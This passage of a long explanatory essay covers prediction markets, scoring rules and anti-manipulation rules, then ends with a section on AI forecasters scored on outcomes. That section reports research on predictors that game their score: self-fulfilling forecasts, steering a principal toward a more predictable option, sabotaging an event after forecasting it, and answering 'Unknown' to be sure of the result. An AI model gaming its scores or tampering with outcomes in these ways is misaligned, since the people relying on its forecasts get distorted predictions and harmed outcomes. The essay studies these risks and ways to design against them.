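The scores in between cancel out, so the company pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. Its loss cannot exceed $250, however many people trade. The logarithmic version, which Chen and Pennock say companies including Yahoo and Microsoft used, also limits the loss. For two outcomes and a starting forecast of one half, the limit is about 0.69 times a number the company chooses. A higher number lets traders bet more before the price moves much.

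Ben lowered the forecast, so he gains if the delivery is late. Replacing the ordinary rule with the aligned one wouldn't change his gains or losses, because he would receive the bonus for an on-time delivery as part of his own score but have to pay it back as part of Ann's. To remove his motive, the company has to give him a bonus that he doesn't have to pay back, and do the same for every trader.

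Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. Chen and Pennock explain that the principal must pay each forecaster more for the desired outcome than that forecaster could make in the market by preventing it. Shi and colleagues' proof covers markets in which each person trades only once. Someone who trades repeatedly may also bluff by moving the price the wrong way, then profit from other people's mistakes.

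A company can make any rule cheap by shrinking the payments, so a fair comparison requires both mechanisms to give forecasters the same incentive to become informed. In a 2009 erratum, Shi and colleagues defined this incentive as the amount a forecaster risks losing by always giving the same dummy report. Under the quadratic rule in the example, the safest dummy report is 0.5. When the true probability is 0 or 1, a forecaster who gives that report earns $250 less than by reporting honestly, so the incentive is $250.

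A short argument shows why the cost grows in the two-outcome case. Suppose an aligned rule gives each forecaster an incentive of $250, and nobody expects to lose money by taking part honestly. A forecaster who always reports zero then has an expected payment of at least $0, because the rule never pays less for an on-time delivery than for a late one. For the incentive to be $250, there must be some probability at which an honest report earns, on average, at least $250 more than a report of zero. G is therefore at least $250 at that probability and, since it never decreases, also when an on-time delivery is certain.

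With 20 forecasters, all certain that the delivery will be on time, the company pays at least $5,000, compared with at most $250 in the ordinary market. The p² rule, without the extra constant, would cost the company $20,000.

The company makes these large payments when it gets what it wanted. If an on-time delivery is worth $1 million, it may be willing to pay 20 people, but it is less likely to accept paying 2,000 traders at least $500,000. Aligned rules therefore suit a small panel better than an open market. They may be unnecessary for employees who would lose more by missing a deadline than they could gain from the forecast, as in the model by Di and colleagues.

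### Paying people to predict their own work

A worker who forecasts when a task will be done can usually decide to finish it later. Since 2009, IBM had used a system called Blue Sheet that compared managers' predictions for software tasks with actual completion times and recognized the top scorers. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) found some evidence that workers and managers were colluding, although much of the data was self-reported.

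A scoring system can easily encourage harmful manipulation of the outcome. Suppose a manager predicts how many days a worker will take to finish a task. The manager loses points equal to the square of the prediction error, and the worker scores twice the predicted time minus the actual time. If the task takes five days at full effort and the manager predicts this correctly, the worker earns 5 points. If the two agree on ten days and the worker takes ten, the worker earns 10 points and the manager still loses none.

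Bacon and colleagues derived a family of rules that avoid the problem. For a task that can take at most ten days, one of them gives both people a score of

(10 − actual days)² − (actual days − predicted days)².

Predicting five days and taking five earns each of them 25 points, while agreeing on eight and taking eight earns only 4. If the prediction is eight, the worker still does better to finish in five, which earns 16. The score rewards an accurate prediction but always falls when the work takes longer, so it applies the principle of an aligned rule to the length of the work.

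The model assumes that workers have no strong wish to slack off, so the rule may not be enough to persuade someone to work overtime. Workers can also exploit the rule by increasing the number of predictions that are scored. If scores are never negative, a worker with two unrelated subtasks always gains by having them scored separately, even though the company learns nothing about the second from the first. If updates are allowed, a team could submit many predictions just before finishing. Asking for updates at fixed intervals might reward people for working slowly enough to make another one.

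Sometimes the principal only wants people to be predictable. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) consider a worker who must say in advance whether she will take a photograph by day or at night. There is a 70 percent chance of sun, 20 percent of cloud and 10 percent of rain. Apart from any payment for the forecast, daytime work is worth $10 to her in sun, $5 under cloud and nothing in rain. Night work is worth nothing in sun, $5 under cloud and $8 in rain.

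They prove that a strictly proper rule, which pays the most on average only for an honest report, leads her to make a forecast she will want to fulfill. If the rule pays at most $5, her best plan is to forecast a 90 percent chance of daytime work and go out at night only if it rains. If the same formula pays up to $20, she does better by promising to work in the daytime whatever the weather. She then gives up work worth $8 on rainy days to make herself easier to predict. This is harmless to a requester who only needs to plan ahead, but wasteful if nobody needs the extra certainty.

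### Paying for research and effort together

An aligned rule doesn't reward harm, but a principal may also want to pay for useful work. In *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) study an agent who can do research, choose a contract and then take an action that the principal can't see. They show that any menu of contracts is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, because choosing a contract reveals what the agent believes.

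In one example, a television producer can pay for a study of whether viewers prefer shows with a woman in the lead. There is a 70 percent chance that they do. One script has an 80 percent chance of becoming a hit if viewers have this preference and a 40 percent chance if they don't. For a cheaper script, the chances are 50 and 30 percent.

Suppose the better script costs the producer $30,000 more, and the company uses the p² rule at $100,000 per unit. If viewers prefer a woman in the lead, the better script raises the producer's average payment from $25,000 to $64,000, so the producer chooses it. Otherwise it raises the average payment only from $9,000 to $16,000, so the producer chooses the cheaper script. After subtracting any extra script cost, but not the price of the study, the producer expects $26,500 with the study and $19,360 without it, so the study is worth buying if it costs less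 than $7,140. The same payments lead the producer to forecast honestly, do some research and choose a script sensibly.

Papireddygari and Waggoner also give an efficient method for finding the cheapest payments that lead the agent to follow a given plan. But the principal has to know the costs and probabilities, which is much more than it needs to know to avoid rewarding sabotage.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

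These results assume that forecasters care only about their average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success. Under a quadratic rule, an honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while a report of 50 percent pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst chooses the certain payment.

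Under the aligned p² rule, the payment is certain when a forecaster reports zero, so risk-averse forecasters would tend to report too pessimistically. A principal that knows how much they dislike risk can adjust the payments so that they report honestly. Without that knowledge, it could use a rule that works for every degree of risk aversion, but Liu and Saona show that in their model, such a rule lets it do little more than ask which outcome is more likely and pay a fixed prize for the right answer. That rule isn't aligned, because anyone who answers "late" wants the delivery to be late.

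Paying in lottery tickets avoids this conflict. The aligned rule could set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize at (1 + 2p − p²)/2 if the delivery is on time and (1 − p²)/2 if it is late. A forecaster who wants the prize then tries to maximize the chance of winning, however much they dislike risk.

### What the principal has to know

An aligned rule protects only the interests that the principal writes into it. If a company rewards on-time delivery, an employee may deliver a broken program on time. IBM's system also covered the quality of the work, but relied on workers' own assessments of it.

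The principal must also know which outcome it prefers. If it might prefer either of two outcomes, a rule that is safe in both cases must pay the same whichever one occurs, so the rule can't reward accuracy. Shi and colleagues extended their model to a principal with uncertain preferences and found a similar overpayment problem.

A forecast can change the outcome by itself. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives the example of an inflation forecast that causes inflation by leading people to buy goods early. It finds that strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter this manipulation, and proposes a simple class of rules that deters it. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), a principal who uses forecasts to choose between actions can pay the forecaster based on how good the outcome is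 for the principal, plus a proper score too small to change which action is best.

Bets placed elsewhere are a more serious weakness. A forecaster who reported 0.2 under the aligned rule in the table earns $400 more if the delivery is on time. If they also hold 10,000 contracts on a public exchange, each paying $1 if the delivery is late, they still gain $9,600 overall from a delay. Boutilier points out in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* that Shi and colleagues consider no interests beyond the payment for the forecast.

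Boutilier's rules cancel an expert's outside interest in a decision by subtracting whatever the expert gains from it. The company could do something similar by adding $10,000 to the bonus for an on-time delivery, but only if it knew about the contracts. It would also be paying the forecaster to offset a bet they chose to make, and the forecaster could respond by buying more contracts.

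## Barred participants, bet limits and contract design

A company can't offset a bet it doesn't know about, so much of the work of preventing manipulation falls to exchanges, bookmakers, sports bodies and regulators. Their rules reduce the stake, reduce one person's power over the event, make it more expensive to change the outcome, or raise the chance of getting caught and the penalty for it.

### Bans on people who can change the event

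A participant ban tries to remove the betting stake of the people with the most power over the outcome, while leaving everyone else free to bet. Major League Baseball bars players, umpires and team employees from betting on any baseball game. The penalty is a one-year suspension, or a permanent ban if they bet on a game they have a part in. In 2024 the league banned the infielder Tucupita Marcano for life for betting on his own team's games, although he was injured at the time and couldn't play in them. A blanket ban prohibits some harmless bets, but it means the league doesn't have to prove what a player intended.

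Prediction markets have likewise barred politicians from betting on their own elections. In April 2026 Kalshi fined three congressional candidates and suspended them for five years for doing so, according to The Vindicator's *Kalshi fines, suspends 3 congressional candidates for wagering on their own elections* (2026). One of them, Minnesota state senator Matt Klein, said he had bet only $50 on winning his primary. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Suspensions Include State Senator Sponsoring a Prediction Markets Ban* reports that he paid $539.85 to settle the case and that the committee he chairs had recently advanced a bill to ban prediction markets.

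Reports differ on whether Ezekiel Enriquez, who had run in a Texas primary, completed a trade. McGaughy and Robertson (2026), in *Kalshi fines and suspends 3 political candidates for betting on their races*, write that Kalshi blocked his trade in advance. The Block's *Kalshi penalizes three US congressional candidates for wagering on own campaigns* cites Kalshi documents showing that he and Klein each bought less than $100 of contracts.

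Klein presumably wanted to win already, and his bet gave him another reason to. Kalshi defended the ban on the grounds that candidates can influence a market by staying in a race or leaving it, whatever the size of the bet. Suppose traders give a candidate a 30 percent chance of winning, so that contracts against the candidate cost $0.70. The candidate could buy 10,000 of them for $7,000, withdraw and collect $10,000, for a profit of $3,000. If traders gave the candidate a 2 percent chance, the same number of contracts would earn $200. Withdrawing is therefore most profitable for candidates who have a real chance of winning, who also have the most to give up.

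### How proxies get around a ban

A barred person can ask someone else to place the bet. In February 2025, Major League Baseball fired umpire Pat Hoberg, who had shared betting accounts with a friend who bet on baseball. According to Dodger Blue, the league concluded that he should have known about the bets and had deliberately deleted messages central to its investigation. The league found no evidence that he had manipulated a game.

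Kalshi's software blocks campaign staff whose names appear in Federal Election Commission records. By July 2026 the software had stopped dozens of them, but at least one evaded it and showed reporters the trades, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). A list of campaign staff is also unlikely to include a staffer's spouse or roommate.

Using a proxy costs something, though. In the first section's example, a trader with 10,000 contracts could gain $5,000 by interfering, at an expected cost of $3,500 including the risk of a penalty. Suppose the trader now has to work through a friend who takes 40 percent of the gain, and there is a 20 percent chance that the friend keeps all of it. The trader's expected share is

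$5,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 = $2,400,

so the scheme no longer pays. With 100,000 contracts and the same costs, the share would be $24,000 and the scheme would be very profitable. A ban can therefore stop an opportunist with a small bet and still fail against an organized ring. Clase and Porter were both subject to betting bans, and both worked with gamblers who placed the bets.

A player who bets through proxies also leaves evidence that a player betting alone would not. Prosecutors built much of their case against Clase on the messages and bank transfers between him and the gamblers.

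### Caps on bets and bans on some proposition bets

A limit on bet size reduces how much anyone, including a proxy, can stake. On November 10, 2025, the day after prosecutors announced the charges against Clase and Ortiz, MLB (2025) said its authorized sportsbooks would accept no more than $200 on a bet about a single pitch. These sportsbooks cover more than 98 percent of the US betting market. They also agreed to exclude such bets from parlays. Parlays would otherwise have made the cap easy to avoid, since a $200 parlay of five even-odds bets pays $6,400 if all five win.

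The alleged bribes for Ortiz's pitch on June 15, 2025 came to $10,000. At even odds, gamblers who were certain of the result would need 50 bets at the new $200 limit to recover that. If the fix worked seven times in eight, each bet would earn $150 on average, and they would need 67. They would also have to find enough accounts and place all the bets within minutes, without the sportsbooks noticing a sudden rush of money on one pitch.

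The cap does less to stop a pitcher who helps friends without payment, as Clase may have done at first. Ten friends could still win $200 each. The cap may also make any fixing that continues harder to detect, because monitors most easily notice large bets, like the one that exposed Porter.

It is hard to tell whether the cap has reduced fixing. Every pitch at issue in the Clase trial was thrown before the cap, and a fall in known cases could mean either that fixers had stopped or that their bets had become too small to notice.

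Other restrictions ban a type of bet altogether. Ohio, Maryland and Louisiana stopped sportsbooks from taking bets on individual college athletes' statistics in 2024, after the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) urged states to do so. That autumn, the National Basketball Association's betting partners stopped offering bets that players on short-term or two-way contracts would fall below a statistical target. Porter had helped gamblers win this kind of bet while on a two-way contract, which pays far less than a standard one.

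The college ban would have done little to prevent the point-shaving alleged in Philadelphia, because the gamblers bet on the margin between two teams. A player can affect that margin even when sportsbooks offer no bets on that player, and bets on the margin are too popular for sportsbooks to drop.

Critics of limits argue that bettors will move to offshore sportsbooks, but these sites generally don't offer bets on single pitches, according to Birches Health's *MLB, Sportsbooks Announce New Limits on Certain Bets*. Federally regulated exchanges are a more obvious alternative. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed rules to confirm its view that it alone has authority over sports event contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. If the courts agree, a state's ban on a type of bet may not stop an exchange from offering an equivalent contract. Gayed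 (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that trading in sports contracts reached about $6 billion in December 2025.

### Contracts that one person can decide

Bet limits and bans don't change the event itself, but regulators can also keep exchanges from listing contracts on events that one person controls. A US exchange usually lists a contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, including the requirement that it be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains that the exchange must also be able to prevent manipulation by monitoring trades and enforcing its rules.

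The statutory phrase sets no threshold, so the CFTC tried to explain it in 2026. In a March advisory, CFTC staff asked exchanges to consider whether some sports contracts are easier to manipulate than others. Their examples included contracts on injuries, fights and referees' decisions, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026). In September the agency warned about contracts on whether someone will say particular words, meet someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

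Contracts on what someone will say are easy for the speaker to manipulate. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on the call. He then recited five words that traders had bet on. There is no evidence that he had bet on them himself. But a speaker who had could settle the contract in a few seconds at no cost, and an investigator would have no obvious way to prove why they chose those words.

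According to Cross in *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*, the June proposal would likely have blocked micro-bets and contracts on injuries. It was more permissive toward contracts on one player's statistics over a whole game. The CFTC reasoned that no single act decides such a contract, and that a player who tried to rig it would leave a detectable pattern of unusual play.

Porter's case is a strong counterexample to the CFTC's argument. He decided such bets by the single act of leaving the court, and it was the betting that exposed him, not his play. The argument works better for contracts on a high total, because a player can't guarantee one.

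The proposal also left election contracts outside the special review for sensitive subjects, although they still have to meet the general test. But the economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that beliefs about who will win can affect the result. A trader who pushes down a candidate's price could persuade donors that the campaign is failing, and so manipulate the outcome as well as the price. Barring candidates and their staff from trading doesn't prevent this, because anyone with enough money can move the price.

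### The US rule on war, terrorism and assassination

In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC power to block contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if they are contrary to the public interest. According to Cahill (2026), the agency's original rule banned all five kinds without applying that test. Exchanges nevertheless listed many sports contracts.

In 2024 the CFTC proposed to declare every such contract contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026, proposed case-by-case reviews in June, and approved them in a final rule on December 4. Gayed writes that the rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so it can't apply before February 2027.

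Under the new rule, a contract "involves" one of these activities only if something that happens in the activity determines the payout. The rule clearly covers a contract on whether an army will attack a city, but not one on the price of oil, even though a war could double the price. A contract on whether a leader will leave office is harder to classify if it also pays when someone kills the leader.

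In June the CFTC said contracts on war, terrorism and assassination were "highly likely" to fail the public interest test. It worried that the payout could encourage violence, as Bell had intended. It also described a plot in which attackers buy contracts that pay if there is no attack, to make the target look safe and draw attention away from it. The attackers would lose their stake when they struck, but would treat it as a cost of the operation.

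Under the same proposal, the risk of driving trade abroad was a reason to allow a contract. That risk is real, since Polymarket's international site took bets on Khamenei without a death clause. But an American exchange that listed such a contract to compete would give a killer another pool of money to win, so keeping trade at home is a weak reason to allow contracts on a killing.

### Raising the cost of acting and the chance of getting caught

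Other changes do not affect who can bet or which events they can bet on. Averaging a settlement price over a minute makes it more expensive to manipulate. Kalshi's death clause and the 2019 change to credit default swaps remove most of what someone could earn from a killing or an arranged default.

Exchanges have also invested in catching violators. Shana Bautista, a former FBI official who joined Polymarket in June 2026, has a team of 16 and software that combines trading records with social media, banking and campaign finance data. A week before the November elections, she told NPR that Polymarket had investigated "dozens" of election bets. A person familiar with the cases said the company had referred at least two to the CFTC.

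Bautista said her system produced hundreds of alerts a day, so most evidently never lead to an investigation. She also said her team had been able to identify, at least potentially, the people behind the accounts in every case, even on the international site, where people can trade anonymously. The company has an interest in saying so, and the claim covers only the cases it noticed. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the CFTC will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. That should help identify traders on regulated exchanges, but not on an offshore site outside the rule.

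Penalties have so far been small. One of the two cases in the CFTC's February 2026 advisory concerned a trader who had influence over the outcome of a contract. Kalshi took back $246.36 in profit, added a $2,000 penalty and suspended the trader for five years, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). Ignoring the suspension, someone who expects the same profit and penalty breaks even if the chance of getting caught is

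246.36 / (246.36 + 2,000) ≈ 11 percent.

Below that level, the bet makes money on average. The CFTC pointed out that the conduct might also have broken federal laws against manipulation and fraud, which carry much heavier penalties.

Federal enforcement can also reach beyond registered exchanges. In April 2026 the CFTC filed its first insider trading complaint over event contracts, against a soldier who allegedly used classified plans for an American military operation to bet on Polymarket (Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* describes the case). At the state level, Illinois appears to be the seventh to bar its employees from betting with inside information, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi cracks down on candidates abusing platform as Pritzker targets insider trading* (2026).

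### Britain's law against cheating

Britain regulates bookmakers and betting exchanges under one gambling law and relies less on screening bets in advance. The Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Cheating includes interfering with an event that people bet on, and prosecutors don't have to show that the cheat won anything or even improved their chances of winning. This broad definition helped prosecutors in the Lord's Test case, which involved no bets on the no-balls. The Gambling Commission can also cancel a bet that it considers substantially unfair and have the money returned.

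Nobody approves each bet beforehand, so some badly designed ones reach the public. In February 2017 the bookmaker Sun Bets offered 8 to 1 that Wayne Shaw, the reserve goalkeeper of the small club Sutton United, would eat a pie on camera during a cup match against Arsenal. Shaw knew about the bet and ate a pie. The Football Association fined him £375 and banned him for two months, and the Gambling Commission later made the bookmaker's operator pay £84,000.

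An American exchange would have had to certify that a contract on a goalkeeper eating a pie was not readily susceptible to manipulation. Exchanges certify their own contracts, though, so the British and American systems differ less than they appear to. Britain's criminal offense is easier to apply to the goalkeeper, but the American rules give the regulator a clearer way to remove a whole category of contracts before anyone tampers with one.

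### Whether the best-informed people should trade

People who control an event often know the most about it, so barring them can make the forecast worse. The CFTC asked for comments on this problem in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets*. The usual argument for barring them anyway is that the harm from their trades can outweigh the value of their information.

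Suppose a late delivery would cost a company $1 million, and the chance of one is 30 percent. The company can prevent the loss by paying a backup supplier $400,000. If it knows only the 30 percent figure, it takes the risk, because the expected loss is $300,000. An employee knows whether the delivery will be late and could also raise the chance to 95 percent:

| | Chance of late delivery | Company's expected cost |
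|---|---|---|
| Employee barred from trading | 30% | $300,000 |
| Employee trades honestly and the price reveals the truth | 30% | $120,000 |
| Employee causes delays and the price reveals them in time | 95% | $380,000 |
| Employee causes delays and hides the trades | 95% | $950,000 |

Honest trading saves the company $180,000 because the company then pays for a backup only when it needs one. If the price always gave a timely warning, the company would gain from letting such employees trade unless more than about 69 percent of them caused delays. If the employees who caused delays could hide their trades, that threshold would fall to about 22 percent.

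The objection to bans is therefore strongest when somebody can act on the forecast and few insiders would interfere. Google's internal market is a good example, since the prizes were small and employees had jobs to protect. The objection is weakest for bets on a single pitch. The CFTC argued in June that sports prices can help hotels and restaurants near a stadium plan for demand. That is plausible for prices on which team will win, but forecasting the type of the next pitch doesn't help these businesses plan. Because such a forecast has almost no use, the harm from even rare fixing outweighs its benefit.

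Barring insiders also loses little information when many outsiders are well informed. Pollsters, journalists and rival campaigns can forecast an election without the candidate's trades. By contrast, only referees know much about the calls they will make. The CFTC's proposal treated this as a reason not to list contracts on those calls at all, because the remaining traders would be guessing if referees were barred, and letting referees trade would encourage them to fix the calls.

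The hardest cases are company projects and close votes in a legislature, where a few dozen people have most of the information and each has some influence over the outcome. One compromise is to let them bet only on the outcome that the principal wants, just as the Minnesota owners could bet on their own horses but nobody else's. An engineer who expects to miss a deadline would then have to stay out of the market, and traders might not notice that the engineer hadn't bet. A company that wants to hear bad news would do better to bar the engineer from the market and pay for a forecast under an aligned rule.

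## What the betting record implies for AI predictors scored on outcomes

Developers train many AI forecasting models by scoring their probabilities against what later happened. The score acts as an incentive, much as money does for a person, so a model that could affect the events it forecasts might improve its score by changing them. A company that can't trust its engineers' forecasts might therefore face a similar problem if it asks an AI system instead, even though the system has no salary or exchange account.

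Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a machine that is built to predict accurately but ends up interfering with the world, for example through self-fulfilling forecasts. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Sempere and Lawsen compare the flawed incentives on forecasting websites with the ways AI systems exploit badly specified goals. Most of their cases involve misreporting, but they also note that the most accurate forecast of an Ebola outbreak may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths, because people respond to forecasts.

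An outcome-scored predictor is an AI system that developers train or reward by comparing its forecasts with what later happened. The argument from betting assumes that such a predictor scores better if events go the way it forecast, that it can affect those events, and that it tends to do whatever improves its score unless the drawbacks are too great. All three assumptions are true of a boxer who bets against himself, but any of them could be false of an AI model.

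### Whether a model has a stake in the event

During training, an AI predictor can have the same stake as a human forecaster. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with the quadratic scoring rule.

A gambler gets paid when the event they bet on happens, but most AI models are no longer scored after training, so any motive they still have to influence the outcome has to come from habits they learned in training. An agent whose owner tells it to make money by trading is different, because its instructions give it a stake in the outcome for as long as it trades.

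A score can shape forecasters' behavior even if nobody intends to exploit it. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters may learn from the score as feedback, or that those who happen to do what it rewards may end up ranked highest. They found that the public website Good Judgment Open used an improper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". Under this rule, a forecaster would score best by reporting about 74 percent at first.

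Early estimates of the probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office were too high in roughly the way this rule rewards, although Sempere and Lawsen doubted that anyone had inflated them consciously. A single question is weak evidence, but the same process could affect a model that has no concept of cheating.

### Training on questions that are already settled

The main skeptical reply is that most forecasting models learn from past events. A model can't change whether a bill passed in 2024, so training on that question can't reward it for tampering with the outcome.

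*AlphaBet* (2026) makes the point mathematically for a model trained on settled questions. A forecaster can fall short of the best possible score only by missing available information or by failing to report what that information implies. On a live question, it can also improve its score by making the event easier to predict, which raises the best possible score.

A model may also not represent its own forecasts as affecting outcomes. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019), a response to Demski's story, suggests that the machine's model of the world might include a device that makes accurate predictions but not identify that device as the machine itself. The machine would then have no reason to choose a forecast for its effects.

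The reply that models are trained on past questions doesn't apply to all current training. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions each evening about events due the next day, collected the results the following evening and used the scores to update the models. After eight days, all three models' forecasts had improved.

Their questions asked about the highest temperature in Dallas and the words Google would use on an earnings call, among other things. People have apparently already interfered with a thermometer in Paris, and Coinbase's chief executive settled bets about an earnings call in a few seconds. But the models could only search the web, so they had no practical way to do either.

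Even on past questions, a model controls whether its own answer is right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model to answer open questions and state its confidence. When the reward was only a version of the quadratic score, a correct answer given with low confidence earned little more than a wrong one. Adding a fixed reward for correct answers led the model to make low-confidence guesses on hard questions, and it answered "Unknown" only about 4 percent of the time. A model that answers "Unknown" can predict with certainty that it won't be right. Giving that answer is the nearest thing in this research to a predictor settling for a worse outcome because the outcome is easy to predict, though it is closer to slacking than to sabotage.

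The reply also assumes that a model trained on the past will behave the same way once its forecasts can affect events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways that assumption could fail. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, taking the forecast's own effects into account. Or customers might keep choosing whichever models had the best records, including models that had made events more predictable. Hudson doesn't claim to have observed any of this in deployed systems.

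### When the forecast itself changes the event

A predictor can influence an event without tools if people act on its forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. It calls a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the forecast's own effect.

In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run becomes

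p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Under the quadratic rule, this gives the following average losses:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are honest, but the predictor scores best by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast slightly overstates the probability, because announcing it makes a run nearly certain. The best reassuring forecast, about 3 percent, scores worse.

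The problem remains when the forecast has less influence and only one forecast is honest. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.525 plus a quarter of the forecast. A forecast of 70 percent is then exactly right and has an average loss of 0.21. A forecast of 80 percent raises the true chance to only 72.5 percent, but its average loss is lower, at 0.205, because making the event more predictable reduces the loss by more than the forecast's error adds.

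Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule rewards dishonest forecasts in some situations, and that under fairly mild assumptions the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. The error is small when the forecast has little influence, for example because hardly anyone reads it. With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, their bound implies that if raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by at most 1 point, the forecast with the best expected score is off by at most 5 points.

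If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, the principal can design a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to honest as they like. But the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

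These results apply to a predictor that takes its own influence into account. Some training methods instead treat the latest outcome as fixed and move the forecast toward it. In the second example, a first forecast of 50 percent produces a 65 percent chance of a run. Moving the forecast to 65 percent raises that chance to about 69 percent, and the forecasts eventually settle at 70 percent, which is honest.

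A predictor that forecasts honestly and has no incentive to cause a run could still cause one if its first forecast is poor. In the first example, the same method settles at 10 percent if the first forecast is below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it is above.

### Making predictors compete

A principal can avoid some of this by asking the predictor what would happen under each option and then choosing one. If the forecasts affect the event only through that choice, the forecast for a given option no longer changes its own accuracy. But the predictor can now influence which option the principal picks.

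Hudson explains the problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, restated here in terms of suppliers. Supplier A has a 50 percent chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 25 percent chance. If the predictor reports both honestly, the company picks A, and the predictor's average loss under the logarithmic rule is 0.69. If the predictor says that A has only a 20 percent chance, the company picks B, which is easier to predict, and the loss falls to 0.56. Nobody discovers the lie because the company never tries A.

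Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. When they disagree about an option, the company acts on the more optimistic forecast. If one predictor says 20 percent for supplier A and the other says 50 percent, the company picks A. On average, the honest predictor gains 0.22 and the liar loses 0.22. If both are honest, each expects a net score of zero whichever supplier the company picks, so neither gains by steering the choice toward the more predictable one.

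Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, in any equilibrium, the company picks the best option and both predictors report that option's chances truthfully. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can guarantee this. The company therefore doesn't have to tell the predictors which outcomes it prefers, whereas it would have to under a rule aligned with its own preferences.

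Hudson also trained small models in an artificial setting with eight options and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models became good at forecasting the outcomes of the options they steered the principal toward, but worse at forecasting across all the options. The principal's results also stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the principal's results kept improving.

The experiment partly supports the skeptics. When Hudson took a model that had already learned to manipulate the choice and stopped rewarding it for its influence, much as training on past data would, the manipulation declined. Competition between two different predictions from the same model reduced it faster. But training first on historical data made no major difference to the main results, so it didn't prevent manipulation once the model was rewarded for influence. Hudson built that reward into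 the training, so the experiment can't show how often it would arise by accident.

### Why zero-sum betting still has fixers

Betting is also zero-sum, apart from fees and the bookmaker's margin, yet Ante Sapina still rigged football matches to win money from bookmakers. In Hudson's model, competition removes the motive to manipulate outcomes because the predictors end up making the same forecast. The two sides of a bet hold opposite positions, so each can still gain by changing the outcome.

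Suppose two predictors report r₁ and r₂ under the quadratic rule, and each receives its own score minus the other's. If the event happens, the first predictor gets

2(r₁ − r₂)

more than if it doesn't. With reports of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.4, so the first predictor has a stake in the event and the second has an equal stake against it. The stakes disappear only when the two agree.

In Hudson's model, predictors can affect the outcome only through the principal's choice, but a fixer acts outside the market. For example, a delivery might have a 30 percent chance of being late, and one predictor might have access to the warehouse's software. That predictor could forecast a 95 percent chance of a late delivery and then cause the delay. Its squared error would be 0.0025, while a rival that honestly reported 30 percent would have a squared error of 0.49.

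Hudson also assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities. A secret plan to interfere is private information, so it breaks that assumption. Ordinary differences in information can also weaken the result. If one predictor has much better information about supplier B, its expected score is higher than its rival's only when the company picks B.

Han and colleagues' training method is competitive in a similar way. Each model answers a question four times, and the method reinforces answers that score above the group's average. If all four answers are 0.9 and the event happens, none beats the average, so the model gains nothing even if one attempt caused the event. But if three answers are 0.5, and the fourth attempt answers 0.9 and makes the event happen, the first three each have a loss of 0.25 and the fourth has a loss of 0.01, which is 0.18 better than the average. Scoring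 answers against one another removes the reward for making events more predictable for everyone, but it would still reward an unusual forecast followed by tampering.

It would also cancel the bonus in a principal-aligned rule, as a market scoring rule does, because all four attempts share the same outcome.

### Power, punishment and many copies

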